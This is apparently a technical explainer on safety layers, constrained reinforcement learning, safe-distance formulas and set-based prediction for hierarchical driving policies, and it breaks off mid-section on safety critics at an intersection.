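# Safety layers and fallback controllers for hierarchical reinforcement learning in autonomous driving

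## Learned driving decisions and the layers that guard them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to make better decisions by trial and error, using a numerical score. In automated driving, it is an alternative to hand-written rules, which grow in number as engineers try to cover more kinds of traffic situations. Most of the research takes place in simulators, where crashes cause no injuries or damage.

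Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the driving task into two levels. A high-level policy makes the slower choices, such as which lane to take, which gap to enter or what speed to aim for. A low-level controller turns each choice into steering and acceleration. Training both levels to avoid crashes does not make either one safe, so engineers add safety layers, which are components that check, limit, correct or replace the output of a learned policy.

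### One decision at a junction

In a simulated example, a car waits at a junction to cross a busy road. Researchers call the car whose decisions they study the ego vehicle. Its *state* at any moment consists of its own speed and the distance and speed of each approaching car. It has two possible *actions*, wait and cross. After each action, the simulator returns a *reward*, a number that the designer has assigned to outcomes such as progress or a collision. A *policy* is a function from states to actions, and a learned policy is one produced by training, usually as a neural network.

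One reward says little about a decision whose consequences arrive seconds later. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Distinct Behaviors* (Chen, Wang and Tomizuka, 2018) sets it to 0.999 with fifty decisions a second, so a reward two seconds away keeps about 90% of its weight and a reward a minute away keeps about 5%.

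The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where s′ is the next state. Many algorithms learn Q directly from this equation. The simulated car acts, mostly by its current estimates and sometimes at random. The program stores each state, action, reward and next state, then adjusts the network so that the two sides of the equation agree more closely on the stored examples. At the junction the trained network produces one number for waiting and one for crossing, and the policy takes the action with the higher number.

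### Options and the two time scales

A flat policy, meaning one without a hierarchy, chooses a new action at every time step. At ten steps per second, a five-second lane change takes fifty decisions, and the training algorithm must determine which of them deserve credit for the result. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this long-range credit assignment as a drawback of using short, low-level actions.

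*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proposed the *option*, a way of acting over a period of time while continuing to respond to the state. An option has an initiation set (the states in which it may start), a policy, and a termination condition. An ordinary action can be treated as an option that ends after one step (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, define a lane-change option for a simulated three-lane highway. The option can start only if the ego vehicle is at least 5 cm from the centre of the target lane, is moving at 3 m/s or more, and passes a safety check on the predicted end of the manoeuvre. While active, it steers toward the target lane at a rate that completes a full change in about five seconds at top speed. It ends when the vehicle is within 5 cm of the lane centre, when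 speed falls below 3 m/s, or when the safety check, repeated at every step, fails. The speed condition prevents a car in a traffic jam from staying in a lane change indefinitely.

The high-level policy chooses again only when the current option ends. If the option lasts k steps, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its value as

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\right]$$

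where V is the value of the state in which the high-level policy regains control. The first term lumps together everything that happened in between. That is the attraction of the method, and also a hazard. If another car cuts in two seconds into a lane change, the high-level policy has no say until the option ends, so the termination condition or the low-level controller has to deal with it.

Some designs instead run each level at nearly fixed intervals. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the high level runs once a second and the low level every tenth of a second. The high-level policy picks a lane and a target point in it, a formula generates a smooth curve to that point, and a second learned policy sets steering and acceleration along the curve. In other systems, the lower level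 is a conventional engineered controller.

Driving researchers hope for three things from this arrangement: fewer decisions to learn, steadier behaviour, and skills that they can reuse. The evidence for steadiness is good. Small fluctuations in a network's output go straight to the wheels if the network controls the steering alone. In Jin and colleagues' highway tests the flat policy held an average steering angle of 0.086 radians, about five degrees, against 0.012 for their hierarchy. De Cooman and Suykens likewise found that their flat policy's lane changes varied widely in duration and were often too abrupt, whereas those built from options took about five seconds each. (That regularity came from the designers, who wrote the manoeuvre by hand.)

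Chen and colleagues gave early evidence for the other two hopes. Their simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 8 to 12 m/s when the light turns yellow, and has to pass or stop. They first trained low-level controllers for passing and for stopping for 2,000 iterations, then trained a high-level policy to choose between them for only 150 more. A flat policy trained for 5,000 iterations did worse. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, but a response halfway between firm braking and firm acceleration suits neither passing nor stopping. The flat policy settled on always trying to pass, even though the designers penalized violations very heavily. Counting only the 150 iterations makes the hierarchy look somewhat better than it was, since it leaves out the earlier 2,000, but the low-level controllers could then be reused for other tasks.

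Qiao, Tyree and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Planning*, studied a car that must halt at a stop line with other vehicles in front of it. The high-level policy chose between two options, "stop at stop-line" and "follow front vehicle". In 100 simulated cases, the learned system succeeded in 93, overran the line in 7 and had no collisions. The best of four hand-written rules succeeded in 86 and collided in 14. The learned system's driving was much jerkier than the rule-based driving, and zero collisions in 100 cases is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Qiao and colleagues revised the method in 2020 so that half of the exploratory moves in training came from a hand-written rule, which gave the learner better examples early on.

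A hierarchy can also perform worse than a flat baseline if its subgoals are bad or its low-level skills do not reliably carry out high-level commands, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns. De Cooman and Suykens saw a mild form of this when a high-level policy that could run only one option at a time learned much more slowly than their flat policy. Their best design mixed the two approaches, choosing speed at every step and handling lane changes as options.

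Hierarchy does not by itself make driving safe either. In Jin and colleagues' simulator tests, the flat policy had the lowest collision rate, 0.01%. Their hierarchy had 0.07%, or 0.03% with a safety mechanism added, and a simpler hierarchy with an engineered lower level had 0.33%. The flat policy had fewer collisions because it drove timidly. It averaged 8.9 m/s and changed lanes about once per episode, while the hierarchy without the safety mechanism averaged 12.7 m/s and changed lanes about eight times. The rates are hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues do not state what they are percentages of. The test ran for only 100 episodes, so 0.01% can hardly be the share of episodes that ended in a crash. Still, the hierarchies with rates of 0.07% and 0.03% differ only in the safety mechanism, and the rate was lower with it.

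### Why a crash penalty does not make a policy safe

The obvious way to teach a policy not to crash is to subtract a lot of points for crashing. Go back to the junction and suppose that waiting earns 0, a successful crossing earns 1 and a crash costs 100. If p is the probability of a crash, the action value of crossing is

$$Q(\text{cross}) = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-100) = 1 - 101p$$

Crossing is better than waiting when this number is above zero, which happens when p is below 1/101, or about 1%. In a state where p is 0.5%, crossing has an expected value of 0.495, so the optimal policy crosses. It will crash about once in every 200 such crossings even if training has succeeded, because crossing maximizes the expected reward.

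A larger crash penalty lowers the threshold but does not bring it to zero. With a penalty of C the threshold is 1/(1 + C), so a designer who will accept one crash in a million crossings needs a penalty of about a million. If the designer also subtracts half a point for waiting, to stop the car from blocking the road, the threshold in the original example rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

Published reward functions are far more lenient than this toy example suggests. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared how nine of them scored a drive that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. For each function, they also calculated the crash frequency at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even for the strictest function, that frequency was 2,000 times their rough estimate for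 a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where road standards do not apply, but excluding it changes the results little.

A serious argument for a small crash penalty is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may first teach it never to move, and it then gathers no experience to learn from. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to a realistic value as the driving improves. Either seems better than keeping the penalty small permanently.

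Practice has changed less since then than one might hope. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found collision penalties that designers still set by hand, and formulas that score a near miss the same as a drive with ample room. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports that engineers often craft rewards case by case. Some newer rewards penalize danger as well as damage. Jin and colleagues subtract 10 for a violation such as a collision, and a further amount that grows with the estimated risk of the planned path. The policy can still accept that risk to gain speed, but the added penalty makes doing so less worthwhile.

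Even a perfect reward would leave two other sources of crashes. One is situations that were missing from training. The surrounding cars in De Cooman and Suykens's simulator, and in that of Jin and colleagues, follow standard formulas for keeping distance and changing lanes. These simulated drivers do not fall asleep or reverse down the highway, so a policy trained among them has no chance to learn how to respond to a driver who does. De Cooman and Suykens report no crashes in training or evaluation for any of their policies, including the flat one, and they rightly note that this holds in the simulator they used. All of those policies also worked under hard limits on their actions, so the result is little evidence of what the rewards alone would have achieved.

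The other source is error in the learned values. The network only estimates Q, and it estimates the effect of rare events badly. If crossing in some state carries a 1% chance of a crash, a hundred tries in similar states will include no crash about 37% of the time, and crossing will then look better than it is. Choosing actions by these estimates makes the problem worse, because a policy that takes the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick an action whose value the network has overestimated. De Cooman and Suykens apply the common remedy of training two networks and learning from the lower of their two estimates. This reduces the bias but gives no assurance about any particular junction.

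### Three protections and two meanings of "safe state"

Researchers use three kinds of protection against these failures. Training constraints limit crashes or risk separately from the reward, so the policy cannot make up for exceeding the limit by driving faster. Action checks compare each proposed manoeuvre with predicted traffic, and block or alter the manoeuvre if it looks dangerous. Fallback controllers are separate from the learned policy and take over when a monitor flags its choice as unsafe.

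All three depend on some notion of a "safe state", a phrase the literature uses in two ways. In the first, a safe state is one that violates no safety constraint at this moment. This property is weaker than it sounds. For example, suppose a car with traffic on both sides is travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m behind a stationary truck. It satisfies the constraint "no collision" because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 25 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Determining whether a state is also safe for the future is a separate and harder problem.

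In the second usage, a safe state is the stable condition that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. This is usually a stop, such as standing still on the shoulder. A clearer name for it is the minimal risk condition.

De Cooman and Suykens use both ideas. A state passes their test if the following car could still avoid the one ahead under hard braking, which is a constraint in the first sense. They also define an emergency option, a retreat that can start in any state. It slows the car toward a target speed of zero as fast as the limits allow and moves it toward the nearest region that passes the test. A retreat does not always satisfy the constraints, since a car that stops in the middle of a junction may be violating several of them.

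## When a traffic state counts as safe

Whether a car that has not hit anything yet will stay that way depends on what it does next. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use two sets of states to keep the present and the future apart. The *safe set* contains the states that are safe at this moment. The *feasible set* of a policy π contains the states from which that policy never leaves the safe set:

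$$\mathcal{F}_\pi = \{\, s_0 : s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \text{ with } a_t = \pi(s_t) \,\}$$

In the earlier example, a car approaches a stationary truck at 20 m/s and needs 25 m to stop. If its policy holds that speed until the gap is 20 m or less and then brakes, the car hits the truck at about 9 m/s. When the gap is still 40 m, the car is in the safe set but outside the feasible set of this policy. The policy causes the crash by braking too late, since a car that began braking at 30 m would have stopped 5 m short of the truck. At 10 m/s, braking at 20 m is early enough because the car needs only about 6 m to stop.

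Nobody can simulate a policy forever to find out which states are feasible. The usual method starts with the whole safe set and repeatedly removes the states that lead out of what is left:

$$F_0 = \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}, \qquad F_{k+1} = \{\, s \in F_k : f_\pi(s) \in F_k \,\}$$

Here f_π(s) is the state that follows s under the policy. The late-braking car passes through gaps of 40, 30, 20, 11 and 4 m in half-second steps, and then crashes. The first pass removes the state at 4 m, because the next state is a crash. The second pass removes the state at 11 m, because it leads to the one at 4 m, and the fifth pass removes the state at 40 m. Once a pass removes nothing, every remaining state leads to another remaining state, and the feasible set consists of these states.

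Guan and Li ran this procedure on a simulated highway with an on-ramp and a construction zone. They gave the car a deliberately poor policy, which steered back to the lane centre only when already close to it and otherwise drifted further away. The feasible set shrank to a region near the centreline. A better policy could have stayed safe from a wider region, which they call the maximal feasible set. Some states outside a policy's feasible set are therefore *recoverable*, meaning that other actions can bring the car back into that set. From states outside the maximal feasible set, the car will crash whatever it does. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, call these inevitable collision states and note that they take a lot of computation to identify.

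Other drivers complicate the calculation because one action can then lead to many next states. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, require every possible next state to lie within the set that their safety controller can handle. They work with gridworlds, where a program can list all the states, but traffic has far too many states to list. Guan and Li train neural networks to estimate which states belong to which set, so their guarantee applies to the exact sets and only approximately to the trained system.

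### The safe distance

For two cars in one lane, a formula can replace the repeated removal. Assume that the leader brakes hard without warning and that the ego vehicle, after a reaction time, brakes too. The safe distance is the ego vehicle's reaction distance plus its stopping distance, minus the leader's stopping distance:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_e t_r + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

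The subscripts stand for the ego vehicle and the leader, v is speed, b is braking deceleration and t_r is the reaction time. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, a leader at 25 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s² for both, the terms are 15 m, 56 m and 39 m, which gives a safe distance of about 32 m. If the ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s², its braking distance grows to 75 m and the safe distance to about 51 m. A modest error about the brakes or the road surface can therefore change the safe distance substantially. The tables of permitted lane changes on highways and the point of no return before a junction, which later sections cover, are based on the same calculation.

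The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, which is enough if the leader brakes at least as hard as the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes harder, the two can touch while both are still moving. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) gives a second formula for that case. For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a truck at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², the first formula gives a safe gap of 21 m, but the correct gap is 23.5 m.

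### Time to collision and potential fields

*Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed. At a gap of 20 m, the two cars in the first example have a time to collision of 20/5 = 4 s, so an alarm set at 3 s does not sound. Yet the gap is 12 m shorter than the safe distance. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the same half a second later, they collide after 2.3 s, with the ego vehicle going 9 m/s faster than the leader. The results differ because time to collision is calculated for constant speeds, while the safe distance is calculated for a braking leader.

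The disagreement is greatest when the speeds are equal. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) sets time to collision to infinity whenever the follower is not closing in. By this measure, two cars travelling 5 m apart at 30 m/s appear perfectly safe, although they need a gap of 15 m with equal brakes and the same reaction time.

Time to collision remains popular because it takes little computation, needs no training data and has an obvious physical meaning. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges these advantages but warns that measures of this kind can become unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react to one another. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger,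 Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested time to collision on simulated accidents. When it flagged a pedestrian as critical, it was right 99% of the time, but it flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians. The safe-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, described below, found 28% of them and were right 61% of the time. These low detection rates partly reflect a broad definition of danger. The scores fit the wider of the study's two labelling methods, which counts anyone who could reach the ego vehicle's path as critical, whether or not a collision was likely.

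A *potential field* assigns a risk value to each location. Each vehicle, pedestrian or road edge contributes risk that is highest at the object and falls with distance, and the risk at a location is the sum of these contributions. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) cites 2008 work by Wolf and Burdick that applied the idea to highway driving. The field covers all directions at once and has a gradient, so a planner can steer toward lower risk and a reward function can penalize higher risk.

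Its weakness is that the designer chooses the shape of the hills. Suppose each car contributes a hill of height 1 that halves every 10 m. One car 5 m away then scores 0.71, while three cars 20 m away score 0.75 together, though few drivers would call the second situation more dangerous. The score is not a probability, and a threshold that works in light traffic may be wrong in a jam.

Newer versions build the field from predicted movements instead of present positions. Li and colleagues note that developers usually train the predictor to reduce its average error, whereas risk depends on rare, dangerous movements. Lowering the average error therefore doesn't necessarily improve the risk score, and a risk formula tuned to one predictor may not suit its replacement.

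### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that no policy can guarantee zero crashes, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims for the ego vehicle never to cause a crash and to be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash they can without causing another.

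The RSS safe distance for two cars going the same way adds a pessimistic assumption to the formula above. The ego vehicle may still be speeding up, at a rate a, during its reaction time:

$$d_{\min} = v_e t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} a t_r^2 + \frac{(v_e + a t_r)^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

With a = 2 m/s², the distance in the example increases from 32 m to about 36 m. If the gap falls below this distance, the ego vehicle must brake at b_e or harder once the reaction time is over, until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped.

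The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The ego vehicle starts with a safe gap. The gap cannot reach zero without first becoming unsafe, and from that moment the required braking keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the ego vehicle is at rest. The same argument then applies again. In traffic, the ego vehicle calculates the acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the proof for motion along the lane.

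The guarantee holds only if the leader brakes no harder than b_l. Letting b_l grow without limit would cover every possibility, but the last term would then vanish, as if the leader were already standing still. The required gap in the example would rise from 36 m to 75 m, which is too large for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another.

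### Predicting everything others may lawfully do

RSS needs a separate definition for each type of encounter. *Set-based prediction*, which Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed, computes all the places that other road users could occupy at each future moment. A plan passes the check only if the ego vehicle stays clear of all of them. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici prefer sets to probabilities because a probability distribution can show how likely a collision is but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is free of collisions.

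The calculation starts with every position and speed a vehicle might have now, given the sensor error. The vehicle can then accelerate in any direction at up to 8 m/s². After t seconds, it can be up to ½ · 8 · t² metres from where it would have been at constant velocity, which is 4 m after one second and 36 m after three.

Koschi and Althoff use traffic law to narrow this region. By default, they assume that other vehicles stay on the road, do not reverse, respect priority, exceed the speed limit by at most 20% and leave a safe distance when they merge in front of the ego vehicle. Each rule alone allows more than a real driver would do, and together the rules still allow every lawful move. Leaving out a rule therefore makes the prediction more cautious. The method also adds phantom road users at the edge of the field of view to account for areas that the sensors cannot see. A safe plan must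 also end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. Otherwise, a plan could pass the check for three seconds and leave the car outside any feasible set in the fourth.

The standard objection to planning for the worst case is that the car will hardly move. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early systems that assumed an infinitely long vehicle could emerge from a blind spot at top speed. Such caution can cause deadlock in dense traffic and can create danger by making the car's behaviour hard for others to predict. Pek and colleagues concede that predicted sets can grow over long horizons until they block the whole road.

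If the prediction assumes that an oncoming car obeys traffic law and keeps to the lanes for its own direction, the ego vehicle's lane stays free, even though the car could physically cross the centre line at any moment. The system also keeps the horizon short by checking only the first part of each plan and a safe way out of it, and it repeats the check as new measurements arrive. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* further shrinks the predicted occupancy sets by using earlier observations to rule out some of the vehicles that might be hiding in a blind spot. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, shrink the sets by accounting for how vehicles restrict one another's movements.

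Koschi and Althoff tested the 2020 version in a BMW on four drives near Munich in March 2019. It ran live and handled about 164,000 detected road users and 212,000 phantoms. A planner later run on the recordings found a collision-free path in all but a few situations, which is good evidence against freezing. However, the authorities had not yet approved the planner for use on the road, so nobody saw how other drivers would have reacted to its paths.

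The guarantee covers only lawful behaviour by other road users. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this "legal safety": the ego vehicle causes no accident whatever others do within the traffic rules. When a driver breaks a rule, the system stops assuming that the driver will obey it, so the predicted set grows. This helps against a speeding car that is still far away, but it may come too late if a driver runs a red light when the ego vehicle is already in the junction. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a large language model to choose manoeuvres and set-based prediction to check them, also limits its guarantee to behaviour that fits the assumed rules and models. A limited guarantee still seems better than a car that never enters the junction, partly because anyone can read the list of assumptions and dispute it.

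### Perception error

All these measures depend on positions and speeds, which sensors measure with small errors. Time to collision is most sensitive to these errors when the closing speed is small. With errors of up to 1 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the closing speed, the 4 s in the example could be anything from 3.2 to 5.3 s. If the true closing speed is only 1 m/s, the same errors can turn a time to collision of 20 s into anything from 10 s to infinity. The safe distance is less sensitive. Measuring the leader's speed as 26 m/s instead of 25 m/s makes the calculated safe distance about 3 m too short.

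In a potential field, an error moves a hill, a false detection adds one that the car may brake or swerve to avoid, and a missed object leaves flat ground where there should be a hill. Set-based prediction handles small errors best because it starts from every position and speed within the error bounds. Errors of up to 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed push the edge of the predicted region out by 4 m after three seconds. This leaves the car less room to drive, but its safety guarantee holds as long as the errors stay within the bounds. Gaps in the map also reduce this room. On the BMW drives, the system had to drop the road restriction in 31% of cases for cyclists. Koschi and Althoff attribute most broken limits to poor measurements or incomplete information about the surroundings.

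None of these measures works if the car fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat missed detections as a sensing problem and call for at least two independent systems that can detect any given object. Much research on learned driving ignores the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* applies a safe-distance rule to positions and speeds read directly from the simulator, so its results show how the rule performs with perfect information.

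## Training a policy to choose safe driving goals

A safety check has less to catch when the learned policy proposes dangerous goals less often. Because a policy can offset a crash penalty in its reward by making more progress, researchers often take crashes out of the reward and limit them separately.

### A budget for crashes

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step two scores, a reward r and a cost c. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return J among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

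$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\right] \le d$$

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the cost discount factor γ_c is 1. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash on a trip, so a budget of 0.01 permits one crash in a hundred trips. A designer can at least state and defend this number, whereas the crash rate under a penalty of 100 depends on the rest of the reward.

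However, the budget limits only the average cost across trips. If one trip in a hundred includes a left turn across fast traffic, a policy that crashes at every such turn and nowhere else still meets the budget. Discounting can loosen the limit further. With γ_c at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash 30 seconds into a trip adds only about 0.05 to that trip's cost, so a policy could crash at that point on a fifth of its trips without exceeding the limit of 0.01.

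In theory, a budget of zero would close these gaps, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if every cost is zero. But some simulated trips begin in states from which no policy can avoid a crash, so no policy can meet that budget. Most methods keep the budget d above zero and accept some violations, which *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls unacceptable for driving.

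### A limit in every state

The alternative is to apply the limit to each state separately. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, require

$$v_C^\pi(s) \le d \quad \text{for every feasible starting state } s$$

where v_C(s) is the expected cost from state s onward. The policy can no longer offset a dangerous left turn with ninety-nine easy trips, because the turn has to meet the limit by itself. The word "feasible" excuses the hopeless starting states.

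When d is above zero, this constraint still allows a little risk in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a stricter version, in which the car may never leave the safe set. This is equivalent to requiring every starting state to lie in the policy's feasible set. In their experiments, they relax the limit on expected cost from zero to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious.

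Ma and colleagues found that a policy can meet a safety limit on average and still exceed it in many episodes. Their simulated robots collected bonuses in an arena with fixed and moving obstacles, and at most 10% of their actions were allowed to be unsafe. In one task, a standard method that constrains the average kept unsafe actions to 9.8% overall, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded 10%. In a related task, the cost values were spread roughly evenly on both sides of the limit, which helps explain this result. With a limit in each state, 8 of 100 episodes exceeded 10%, and the robot collected about a third less reward.

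Some of that improvement came from greater caution overall, since the average rate of unsafe actions also fell, to 6.1%. An episode could count as a success even if 9% of its actions were unsafe, which would be too lenient a standard for a car.

### From one penalty to a penalty for each state

Most of these methods enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight λ that the training algorithm adjusts by itself. The policy minimizes

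$$L(\pi,\lambda) = -J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and after each round of training the algorithm changes λ in proportion to the excess cost, without letting it fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d),\; 0\}$$

The multiplier λ acts as a crash penalty that is learned during training rather than chosen by the designer. At the junction from the opening example, it replaces the fixed penalty C, so the car crosses when the crash probability is below 1/(1 + λ). With a budget of 0.01, a measured crash rate of 0.03 and a step size α of 1,000, one update raises λ by 20. If the rate then drops to 0.005, the next update lowers λ by 5.

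The adjustment of λ lags behind the policy. By the time λ is high enough, the policy has trained for many rounds under a penalty that was too low, and λ can then overshoot and make the car too cautious. Zhang and colleagues describe this cycle of violations and excessive caution as a known weakness of the method, even with a single multiplier.

A single multiplier also applies the same weight everywhere. If most violations happen at blind left turns, λ rises until the average is acceptable, and the higher weight also magnifies the small estimated risk at a clear junction. The car hesitates where it could go, and may still be too bold at the blind turn. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the number with a function λ(s), a second neural network that takes the state as input and returns a penalty weight for it:

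$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[-v(s) + \lambda(s)\,\big(v_C(s) - d\big)\big]$$

Here v(s) is the expected return from state s. The weight grows in states where the expected cost exceeds the limit and shrinks toward zero where it is below the limit. In a state that no policy can make safe, the expected cost stays above the limit, so the weight grows without bound.

The trained network therefore also shows roughly how dangerous each state is. A weight of zero marks a state well within the limit, a moderate weight marks one at the boundary, and a very large weight marks one from which the robot probably cannot return to safety. In one of Ma and colleagues' test episodes, moving blocks closed in on the robot and the weight rose above 2, the value they had chosen to represent infinity. The robot turned away and waited, and the weight fell as a block moved off. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive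 Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies the same interpretation of the weights to motion planning for automated cars.

The network makes the oscillation worse. Raising the weight in one state also raises it in similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. When the policy learns to avoid a hazard, its new training data contains few examples of that hazard, so the network can forget the penalty that kept the policy away.

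Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which acts at once while the multiplier is still catching up. They also compute what the multiplier in each sampled state ought to be,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho\,\big(v_C(s) - d\big),\; 0\}$$

with ρ as the strength of the squared penalty, and train the network to match these targets. Across eight simulated robot tasks, training was steadier than with the older multiplier network, and the method had the best overall balance of reward and cost among those compared. Its weights around an obstacle also increased with the robot's speed, as they should if braking takes longer, while the older network rated almost everything as dangerous at high speed.

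The accompanying proof assumes that the networks represent the required functions exactly, and that return is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one. Neural networks in traffic do not satisfy these conditions in general, so the proof offers limited reassurance. A similar gap between theory and practice appears in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), a group that overlaps with this one. Their method maximizes return inside the estimated feasible set and reduces danger outside it. They report zero violations on tasks with few state variables, but only fewer violations than other methods on tasks with many. A junction with ten other cars has many state variables, so it is closer to the second kind of task.

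### Goals that the car can reach

In a hierarchy, the safety constraint can apply to the high-level policy's goals, such as a target position and speed a few seconds ahead. In *Safe-State Enhancement Method for Autonomous Driving via Direct Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to generate such goals for a simulated highway. They object to two common designs, one that adds a module after the policy to remove unsafe goals and one that constrains expected cost and so accepts some unsafe states.

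Their method uses a state-based version of the constrained process, with a learnable safety module that adjusts the strength of the constraint. Three of its authors, Ma, Li and Zheng, also wrote *Feasible Actor-Critic*. The module probably plays the same role as the state-dependent multiplier described above.

Training includes a dynamics module so that the goals are consistent over time and space and within the car's physical abilities. If the goal moves from the left lane to the right lane within half a second, the low-level controller makes the car weave, even if each goal is safe by itself. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s can slow to 12 m/s in one second, so it cannot meet a goal of 10 m/s in that time. Gu and colleagues say that their design removes the need for a model supplied in advance.

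The abstract reports four advantages in simulations of typical highway scenes with uncertainties: better training performance, safer driving when other vehicles interact with the ego vehicle, more intelligent decisions in congestion, and more economical driving on roads with changing slopes. It gives no figures. "More intelligent" is hard to assess without a measure, and the energy result has little to do with safety, so the result for interactive scenes matters most here. That result supports the idea of constraining goals state by state, but it doesn't establish a crash rate.

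*Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) uses a separate module to predict the collision risk of each possible subgoal. The high-level policy picks the best safe subgoal, and a low-level planner drives toward it. An engineer can inspect the predicted risk of a rejected subgoal, which is harder when the policy learns the safety constraint during training. In either design, a low-level controller can still carry out a safe subgoal badly. Jin and colleagues train the two levels together and give each its own safety mechanism.

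### Correcting the action at an intersection

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) constrain the control command instead of the goal. Their policy has no hierarchy and sets acceleration and steering directly. It must turn left, go straight or turn right at a simulated four-lane junction without traffic lights, among up to ten cars that start at 6 to 10 m/s.

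The cost comes from a short prediction. The simulator projects the ego vehicle forward using a model of its dynamics and the other cars forward at constant speed and turning rate, then enlarges their outlines by 20 to 50% to allow for error. Each predicted overlap adds to the cost, and adds more at higher speed. The published algorithm then divides the total by the number of surrounding cars. This seems questionable, because an imminent collision counts for less when more cars are nearby.

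Two networks, the *safety critics*, learn to estimate the discounted future cost Q_c of an action in a given state. The method uses the higher estimate, because underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. It then applies the constraint twice.

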